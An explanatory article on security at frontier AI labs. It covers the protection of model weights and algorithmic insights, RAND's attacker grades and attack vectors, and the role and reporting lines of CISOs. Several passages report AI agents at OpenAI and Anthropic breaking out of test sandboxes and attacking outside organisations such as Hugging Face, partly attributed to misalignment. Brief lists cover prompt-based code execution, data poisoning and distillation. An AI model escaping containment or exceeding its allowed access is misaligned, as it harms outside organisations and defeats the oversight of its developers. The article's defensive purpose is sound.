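# Security at frontier AI developers: threats to model weights and the role of the chief information security officer

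## What a frontier AI lab has to protect

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its time. Like any technology firm, it holds source code, passwords and customer records. It also holds trained models, which cost a great deal to make and very little to copy. Criminals, competitors and foreign governments have reasons to want all of these. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for stopping theft and tampering.

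### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, predicts the text that should follow its input. It does this with a very long calculation that turns the input into numbers and combines them with an enormous set of other numbers, called weights. The weights hold what the model has learned, and the program that runs the calculation is short by comparison.

Training sets a model's weights, starting from random values. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on example answers and graded responses, which shape its manner and teach it to refuse some requests. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights,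 called a checkpoint, so that training can resume after a hardware failure without starting over.

To run the finished model, a server loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and performs the calculation once for each token of the answer, a process called inference. Users of a commercial model never receive the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends text through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's data centre sends text back. Because every request passes through the developer, the developer can have the model refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban the people responsible, as Shakeel Hashim described in *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

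A thief with a copy of the weights escapes all of this by running the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see requests or ban anyone. Refusals offer little protection because further training can remove them. Hashim called such guardrails trivial to strip from models whose weights are public, and the same applies to a stolen model. A developer can disable a stolen password but not a stolen model, and training a better model leaves the stolen one as capable as it was. Hashim's example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn from distribution, but copies still circulate.

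A thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model, but running it costs little compared with training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the amount spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. The rate assumes efficient use of good hardware, so a thief with few chips would pay more and wait longer. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the structure of the weights.

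This discussion covers closed weights, which the developer keeps to itself. RAND left out models that companies publish for anyone to download, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. A company that publishes weights still has other things to guard, including its unreleased models and the authenticity of the file that people download. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a closed model that was among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

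### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security professionals try to protect three properties of data and systems. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. A lab loses it when an intruder copies the model weights to an outside server. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or systems without permission, and a lab loses it when someone plants doctored documents in the training data so that the model misbehaves when it encounters a certain cue. Availability means that the data and systems are usable when people need them. A lab loses it when a gang encrypts the disks of the machines serving the model and demands payment to restore them.

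These properties conflict. Weights would be safest on a machine with no network connection, but the company would then earn nothing from them. RAND treated constant online access as a fixed commercial requirement and noted that it limits how far a lab can isolate its models.

RAND's work focuses mostly on theft, and one good reason is that a lab cannot reverse it. A lab can rebuild lost servers, and it can recover from tampering it discovers if it has a clean copy of the model and can identify it. But undetected tampering could be worse than theft, because every customer would then be using the altered model. A company that measured its security only by whether the weights had leaked would miss this risk.

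### RAND's case for putting the weights first

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people for the 2024 study, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security) and six government security specialists. The researchers gave two reasons for focusing on weights.

A lab has to protect its model weights because they are the product of its data, research, and computing, all of which are expensive. RAND estimated that the computing for GPT-4 would take a single chip thousands of years. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without any of the inputs needed to reproduce it.

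The other reason is that weights are easier to protect. An architecture is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Labs scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from brokers, so they never had exclusive control of it. The weights of a frontier model, by contrast, take up terabytes, which makes copying them slow and conspicuous. Many people use the weights, but hardly anyone needs to read them in full, so a lab can give staff an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it.

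This is a strong argument for spending money on protecting weights first, but it does less to show that weights are a lab's most valuable asset, because half of it is about how easy they are to guard. It also depends on the weights being large. A frontier model may take up terabytes, but a small model built to run cheaply can fit on a laptop, so its size alone gives it less protection. RAND's study explicitly excluded source code, training data, tampering, outages, misuse through the ordinary API, and plans for limiting harm after a model leaks, all of which a CISO has to deal with.

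### The rest of the inventory

The table ranks a lab's assets by how much an attacker could do with each and how far the lab could undo the loss, though other rankings could also be defended.

| Asset | What an attacker gains | What makes the loss better or worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of unreleased models | Abilities that outsiders have had no time to prepare for | The lab may not have finished the safeguards; no way to recall a copy |
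| Weights of released models | Full use of the model without refusals, monitoring or bans | No way to recall a copy |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Anything from a half-trained model to one nearly as good as the final version | Late checkpoints may lack the training that teaches refusals; there can be many copies |
| Algorithmic insights | Better results from every model the attacker trains afterwards | The attacker needs chips, data and engineers; some insights go stale in weeks |
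| Training code | Working versions of many insights at once | Large and tied to the lab's own systems, so harder to reuse |
| Computing clusters | A route to the weights, free computing, or the power to stop the service | The lab can rebuild, at a cost in time |
| Training data | A saving in collection and cleaning | Much of it is public or on sale; expert-written examples are not |
| Customer data | Private conversations and business documents | The harm falls on customers, and the lab cannot make the documents secret again |

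Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, don't fit the order. A stolen key has no value in itself, and the lab can cancel it within minutes of discovering the theft, but until then the thief can access whatever its owner could. A CISO may well spend more time on credentials than on anything in the table.

A lab that strictly controls access to its final weights but leaves last month's checkpoint on ordinary storage has protected very little, because the two may be almost equally capable. RAND's researchers list extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way attackers can get around an access control system.

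Which asset matters most depends on who is judging. A hospital that sends patient notes to a model would rank customer data first, as would a criminal looking for someone to blackmail. A rival lab with plenty of chips might prefer the lab's research insights to its model weights.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Two years after its study of weights, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. An insight may concern the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, or what happens afterward, such as a way of using people's ratings to improve a model's answers. It may also make a finished model cheaper or more capable in use. The definition excludes weights, raw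 data and anything already public.

These methods save a great deal of computing. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that rate, a competitor one year behind on methods would need nearly three times as many chips to keep up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. By public accounts, its models came close to leading American ones with a tenth or less of the computing and budget. The size of that saving is uncertain, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

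Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these can still sell the insight to a developer that has them, and that developer can use it to improve each later generation of its models. For example, an adversary that learned how to train models on human ratings before anyone published the method would not have gained a model it could deploy, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more usable.

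Insights are hard to guard mostly because they are small. A two-terabyte file takes about 44 hours to leave a building over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and a lab can watch for such a transfer or cap outgoing data. An insight can be a few sentences long, so it can leave in a phone call, a photograph of a whiteboard, or the memory of someone who changes jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A researcher could have given that mechanism away in casual talk at a party.

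An insight is also harder to keep secret when many employees need it for their work and when it exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of those. Some methods are also visible from outside. Competitors could see that reasoning models existed, and start working out how to build them, just by using one.

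The study catalogues 44 attack vectors, meaning separate techniques an attacker might use, in nine categories. The categories run from malicious code and stolen credentials to bribery, eavesdropping, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Most of the list comes from RAND's earlier work on weights. Six vectors are new:

- questioning staff in ways that draw information out of them
- former employees
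- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

Five of the six involve watching, listening or talking. The lab's own AI tools can also leak information, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees material from projects they don't have permission to see.

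Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels to guard against these routes. Each level is meant to withstand attackers at the matching grade of RAND's scale, and adds to the protection a lab gives its weights. The lower two levels are close to ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats and divided networks. At levels 4 and 5 a lab would need isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and it might need help from the state. The upper four levels all rely on compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know the whole of any secret and fewer devices hold it. This hinders research more than the equivalent protection for weights does, because researchers make progress by talking to each other, which compartments restrict. A lab might therefore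 reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

The study relies on the judgement of twenty specialists, who rated whether each technique was feasible for each grade of attacker at a workshop in May 2025. They named human intelligence, which means getting secrets out of people, as the most serious category. They also judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees. These ratings show what practitioners fear, but they are not a count of thefts. The researchers did not try to measure what losing any particular insight would cost, or say which insights deserve protection.

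### Discoveries made by a model

A lab can also hold a dangerous secret that one of its models discovered. This became publicly known at the end of 2026 through events in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers of results found by unreleased Claude models on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's encryption. According to Anthropic's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the main result was a faster quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards. It was faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Three independent researchers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) called the attack completely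 impractical, since building the computer it requires would take more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing.

Unpublished discoveries are more worrying. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*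 said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published.

The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement backing the government, Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed. "No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote in a post quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

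A finding like this poses the same problems as an algorithmic insight, since it may amount to a few pages of mathematics, but it mostly endangers people outside the lab. Adversaries already collect encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, so a leaked method could expose messages that people sent years ago. The lab also can't keep the finding entirely to itself, because others need to know about it to replace the weak encryption. Each reviewer, agency and partner company that learns the details adds to the risk of a leak.

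Even a careful warning can reveal something about the discovery behind it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to work out what had been found. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption that needs no quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. The government has confirmed neither account, and the NSA's guidance did not say that anyone had broken the algorithms it listed.

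A CISO's inventory therefore has to include what the models produce. The record of a research session with an unreleased model, the draft paper and the emails to reviewers may all need the same protection as the model's weights. The weights also become more sensitive, because a thief who copied the model could ask it to look for the same weakness again. In their joint statement, summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies said they expected such abilities to become widely used, including by cybercriminals and US adversaries.

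## The CISO's post and the methods brought from other technology firms

Jason Clinton became Anthropic's CISO in 2023. According to IT Revolution's profile, *Jason Clinton*, his work covers security engineering, detection and response, physical security, compliance and IT, and he also promotes the security side of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In that policy, the company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.

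An ordinary software company also needs the first five of these, though it may divide them among several executives. Each of the five involves something more at a lab.

| Part of the job | At an ordinary software company | What a frontier lab adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security engineering | Building protections into products and servers | Letting staff use the weights without being able to copy them |
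| Detection and response | Spotting intruders and removing them | The intruder may be one of the lab's own models |
| Physical security | Badges, locks and cameras | Searching offices for hidden microphones |
| Compliance | Showing customers and auditors that the company meets security standards | Answering governments that ask how the lab protects its weights |
| Corporate IT | Laptops, accounts, email and chat | Research secrets sit in the chat messages and documents |
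| Promises in the safety policy | Usually none | Having protections ready before the lab releases a more dangerous model |

In late 2023 Clinton told VentureBeat that he probably spent almost half his time protecting one file, the weights of Claude. Few CISOs elsewhere have a single file that matters so much. He said Anthropic worried more about the technology spreading to people who would misuse it than about losing valuable property.

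Hidden microphones are a real concern for AI developers. In October 2024, Anthropic said it would start sweeping its offices for hidden devices, set up an executive risk council and build an in-house security team. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that the council and the team were in place by the following March. Two years after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in one of its conference rooms.

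The safety policy can also set the CISO's deadlines. Under the version Anthropic announced in March 2025, the company would add new security protections before rolling out any model that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. The security team's deadline therefore depends on how quickly the researchers make progress, which nobody knows in advance.

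AI developers also have to worry that their own models will break into another business during testing, a risk most software companies don't face with their products. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The same abilities help defenders. By August, OpenAI used AI systems to sort almost all of its initial security alerts before a human analyst saw them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). People still made the decisions with serious consequences.

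### Who has held the post

Clinton came to Anthropic after 11 years at Google, where he last worked in infrastructure security for the Chrome browser. He defended against advanced persistent threats, which are patient, well-funded intruders, often working for governments, who try to stay in a network unnoticed. The Stack reported that Anthropic hired Vitaly Gudanets as CISO in 2025 and made Clinton his deputy. Gudanets had run security at Netflix for nearly four years and before that had spent more than a decade at Google, where he rose to vice president of security engineering, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. IT Revolution still listed Clinton as deputy in December 2026, which suggests the arrangement has lasted, although Gudanets doesn't appear in the listing.

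Matt Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security hire, when it was a small research lab preparing to launch GPT-3. The company made him CISO in September 2024 and brought in Dane Stuckey a month later to share the title, Hindustan Times reported. Stuckey had been CISO at Palantir, a data analysis company with many government contracts. He started there in 2014 as a detection engineer, someone who builds the systems that spot intruders. According to Mint's *Who is Dane Stuckey, OpenAI’s new Security Executive?*, he had already spent over ten years in forensics, incident response and related work for companies, government and intelligence agencies. Storyboard18 (2026) reported that Knight resigned in January 2026, after leading the launch of Aardvark, an OpenAI project that uses AI to strengthen software defences. In November a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV identified Stuckey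 as CISO.

The equivalent post at Google DeepMind is vice president of security and privacy, which John "Four" Flynn took in May 2024. He had managed Google's security operations team from 2005 to 2011 and had then been director of information security at Facebook and CISO at Uber and Amazon, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*.

Three of these five people had worked in security at Google, and only Knight had grown into the job as his lab grew. The labs had few other places to recruit from. "There are no AI security experts, because it just doesn't exist," Clinton told VentureBeat, so he looked for very good security engineers who could learn fast. Flynn similarly described himself to SecurityWeek as a technical CISO with an engineering background. He taught himself AI largely in his spare time and keeps scientists on his team because he doesn't claim to be one.

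### Operation Aurora and what Google built after it

In January 2010 Google announced that intruders working from China had broken into its corporate systems the month before and stolen intellectual property. The attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and one of their aims seemed to be reading the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The security firm McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora. Flynn was managing Google's security operations team at the time.

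According to press reports that spring, the break-in began when an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message. The linked page took over the employee's computer. From there the intruders reached the computers of software developers in California, and then a store of Google's source code.

Like most companies at the time, Google put its strongest defences at the edge of its network. A computer inside the network could reach many things that an outside computer couldn't, so an attacker who took over one employee's machine gained the same access.

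Google responded by no longer treating its office network as safe. It called the new design BeyondCorp and described it in papers from 2014 onwards. The general approach is known as zero trust. An employee opening an internal tool goes through a gateway, whether she is at her desk or in a café. The gateway checks her identity and a certificate showing that the company manages her laptop. It also looks the laptop up in an inventory that records whether its software is up to date. It then compares the results with the rule for that tool. The payroll system might require a member of the finance team on a fully updated laptop, while the lunch menu requires much less. Because the gateway checks every request, a laptop that falls behind on updates can lose access in the middle of the day.

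This does little against an attacker who alters the company's own software, which someone inside a source code store might try next. Google guards against this with verified builds. An engineer proposes a change to the code, and a second engineer must approve it (a form of two-party authorization). A central service, which neither engineer controls, turns the approved code into a working program and signs a record of what went into it. Before a server runs the program, it checks that record against a policy. If someone compiled the program on a laptop or added code that nobody reviewed, the server won't start it.

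Other companies took more interest in build security after 2020, when Russian intelligence officers got into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network software. They added malicious code to an update that up to 18,000 customers installed. Reviewing the source code would not have caught this, because the attackers made the change during the build. In 2021, Google published a framework based on its own practice.

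Google also stopped engineers from working directly on production systems, the servers that run its services for customers. In the traditional arrangement, an engineer logs in to a server and types commands, and anyone who steals her credentials can do the same. In the newer one, she asks an automated tool to make the change. The tool checks that the change is safe and permitted, makes it, and records it. Engineers can still get direct access in an emergency, but using it raises an alert and someone reviews it afterwards. The newer arrangement prevents accidents as well as attacks, which makes it easier to persuade engineers who don't think much about spies to accept it.

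### What carries over to a lab

Clinton and Gudanets both worked at Google while it was building much of this. Google's methods suit the part of a lab that serves finished models to customers. The program that loads the weights and answers requests is fairly small, and engineers can review every change to it. A lab could let only verified builds of that program read the weights and block all employees from logging in to the machines, so staff would send requests to the model as customers do.

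Research is much harder to fit into this scheme. An engineer at an ordinary software company can write a new feature using invented test data instead of real customer records, but an AI researcher often needs the model weights themselves. She may load a recent checkpoint, run an experiment she wrote an hour ago, and change it later that day. If every version needed a second person's approval, either the work would slow badly or the approvals would become a formality. One compromise is to let researchers run any code they like inside a closed cluster and strictly check anything leaving it. This protects the weights better than it protects insights that a researcher can remember.

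OpenAI has had this problem with its internal tools. Employees often modified them for their own work, including the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. Three people told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of these tools and did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

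Some practices brought from large technology companies may weaken security. Google keeps most of its code in a single shared repository, a "monorepo", so that engineers can find and reuse each other's work. OpenAI did the same. Five people told Reuters that, as a result, anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. The repository's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models.

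The chat system is another weak point. OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which other companies run, though it has since restricted access to sensitive work. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used a model made by Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and then reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. One of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, said to the New York Times, "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" Anthropic also uses Slack, and in October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had got into channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. But Anthropic described the data as some business contact details and basic account records.

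A fair reply to Pedhapati is that building everything in-house takes years and good engineers, and a chat system written in a hurry could easily be worse than Slack. But a lab that rents its tools has to accept whatever security the vendors provide. Google DeepMind has an advantage because its parent company has already built so many of its own tools.

Zero trust was partly a response to a state attacker, so it should help labs against such attackers. But it checks the user and the device, and a spy employed by the lab can pass both checks. Google invented BeyondCorp, yet in January 2026 a jury convicted one of its former employees of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about its AI technology on behalf of China. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns investors in the filing that people might seek jobs there under false identities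 to steal information.

Growth makes all of this harder. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in late 2023 and about 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. At least 94% of the staff had been there for less than three years. Every new employee needs a laptop, an account and a set of permissions, and somebody has to choose those permissions. The security team also has more trouble spotting unusual behaviour, because hardly anyone has been in the same job long enough to establish a normal pattern.

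The computers change just as fast. Clinton said in 2023 that new chips and clusters arrived so often that what had been true a month earlier no longer was. He also predicted that within a year or two companies would go from patching their software monthly to patching it daily, because attackers would find flaws much more easily. OpenAI has since done something close to that in one concentrated effort. Its *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people from its security, product and research teams used AI models to find and fix weaknesses in hundreds of systems.

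### Whom the CISO answers to

A CISO can know what needs fixing and still lack the authority to get it fixed. In 2023 Clinton was one of only three senior leaders who reported to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2025 the company appointed Rahul Patil as chief technology officer (CTO), and its announcement put him in charge of engineering "across product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science, and security". Patil reports to the president, Daniela Amodei, according to New India Abroad's *Rahul Patil made AI brand Anthropic's CTO*. The announcement doesn't mention Gudanets, but its description of Patil's job suggests that the CISO is now at least two reporting levels further from the chief executive than Clinton was.

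This may not have weakened the post. Most security fixes are engineering work, and a CTO can tell engineers to do them. A chief executive with thousands of employees also can't supervise everyone he supervised when there were 300. But the CTO is also responsible for releasing products and getting new clusters running. When a security request would delay either, he can decide the matter before the chief executive hears about it.

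OpenAI's experience suggests that having the CISO work directly with a top executive does not guarantee that security takes priority either. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation from September 2026, cites employees who said that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. They said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Even with Brockman involved, according to the employees, the company put release dates ahead of security.

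The CISO might also be able to take security problems to the board of directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, while the founders share a single special vote that outweighs all the others on ordinary business. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. However they are chosen, directors can act on a security problem only if someone tells them about it. At OpenAI, they sometimes heard from staff.

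### The warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI employees took concerns about the company's security to top executives and the board before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

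In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the danger that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company, which would mean that every employee could read sensitive details about GPT-4.

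The New York Times found a similar pattern in 2026. Two employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. Some months later, the models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

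Outside researchers also had trouble getting a hearing. When Hacktron reported its break-in, Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report languished in the official channel until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were all responsive, he said, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

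OpenAI disputes the general picture. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed that the security programme was working. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that OpenAI acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised, but recognised "a need to move faster".

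Most of the critics are anonymous, and people who leave a company or lose an argument there may remember it unkindly. But other evidence supports some of their claims. The Times saw the emails about testing. Hacktron reached the monorepo from outside, so the worry about it was not just theoretical. Brockman conceded in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face incident showed the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. None of this proves that better security would have prevented that attack, or that OpenAI was much worse than its rivals, whose staff may have talked less to reporters.

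By November, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August.

It matters that the head of product did this, because a security team can list what needs fixing, but the engineers who know the systems usually work for someone else. Sottiaux could reassign them. The arrangement could work very well as long as he treats security as urgent, but he also has products to ship and could presumably move the engineers back when the next release falls behind.

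### Power to delay work

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how the company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions during the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in the company's safety framework. In September, after new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

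Anthropic also stopped some of its model testing after its systems attacked outside organisations. It resumed the testing by the start of September under new rules, according to Kobie's (2026) *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company partly blamed misalignment, meaning that the model behaved in ways its developers did not intend. A CISO can build a stronger sandbox, but the people who train the model have to deal with the misalignment.

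These expensive decisions show that a lab's leaders will stop work after something has gone badly wrong. The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives wanted more monitoring before anything had happened, when they had only a risk to weigh against a release date. A CISO in that position needs either the authority to stop a test or a rule that stops it automatically. Anthropic's March 2025 policy had such a rule for releases, under which a model above the threshold could not be released until its protections were in place. However, the company writes that policy and can change it.

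## Who might attack, and by which routes

A CISO who wants to delay a release must be able to say who might attack, how they would get in and how likely they are to succeed. Security teams work this out with a threat model. They pick an asset, list who might want it, trace the routes each attacker could take, and estimate the chance that each route works.

A criminal gang might want to steal a late checkpoint from a lab's research cluster and demand money for not publishing it. The gang could trick a researcher into typing her password into a fake login page, then use her account to find the file and copy it off the cluster. If the lab requires researchers to log in with a physical security key, the fake page no longer works, and the gang will probably look for an easier victim. A foreign intelligence service is more patient. It might get around the security key by paying the researcher for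 the file or getting one of its own people hired.

The estimate also depends on how many groups try. A route that works one time in fifty hardly matters if one group tries it each year, but if a hundred groups try it, at least one will probably get through. Nobody has good figures for this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), which uses RAND's attacker grades to estimate how much AI adds to the danger, surveyed nine cybersecurity experts in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Their answers varied much more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage done than on the other factors.

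### Five grades of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five operational capacities, since a lab can't write a separate plan for every hacking group.

| Grade | RAND's name for it | Comparable to | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
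| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, a state's ability to intercept communications |
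| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of anything public | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same kinds of state help, plus access built up over decades |

The grades describe operations, and one organisation can run operations of several grades. A capable gang that sends the same email to thousands of companies is making an OC2 attack, even if it could mount a much stronger one against a target it cared about. RAND thought the leading cyber powers could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations worldwide reach OC5. A lab worried about China therefore has to guess whether it would be one of China's few top-priority targets or one of its many routine ones.

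The grades of attacker differ widely in their access to zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to anyone able to fix them. RAND found zero-days on sale for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and the cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's entire budget. A state may not have to pay, because it can order its own security researchers to hand over what they find. According to RAND, Chinese law requires people to report new flaws to the government before they tell the software's maker. A lab that monitors its machines and has a second line of defence can often stop an intruder who has two zero-days, but an intruder with fifty can use some of them on the monitoring software.

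OC3 is an awkward category because it combines professional gangs with employees who may have no hacking skills. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though only some of the measures are the same.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

To find out how these attackers might reach a model's weights, RAND's researchers searched published work and asked the 32 experts they interviewed for suggestions. They then looked for evidence that someone had used each technique successfully against a real system. A technique without such evidence could still make the list if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said that attacks using it had happened but remained secret. The final list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories.

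Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking. In the first, attackers exploit a software flaw to run unauthorized code on a computer. In Operation Triangulation, spies used four zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) to get into the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company whose staff were presumably more careful than most.

Attackers who compromise credentials log in as someone else, so they don't need to exploit a software flaw. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung largely by deceiving people and hijacking phone numbers.

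A more ambitious attacker can undermine the access control system itself. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The intruder made false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

Attackers can sometimes bypass the security system altogether. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, including backups of employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. Someone had created a token for sharing files that gave access to far more than they intended.

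The AI-specific category includes flaws in the software that trains and runs models, tampering with that software, and prompts that make a model run an attacker's code. It also includes two ways of reconstructing a model from its answers, including distillation. RAND's examples include flaws in Ray, a software framework that many leading AI companies use. The flaws let attackers compromise models, read sensitive data and use the companies' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

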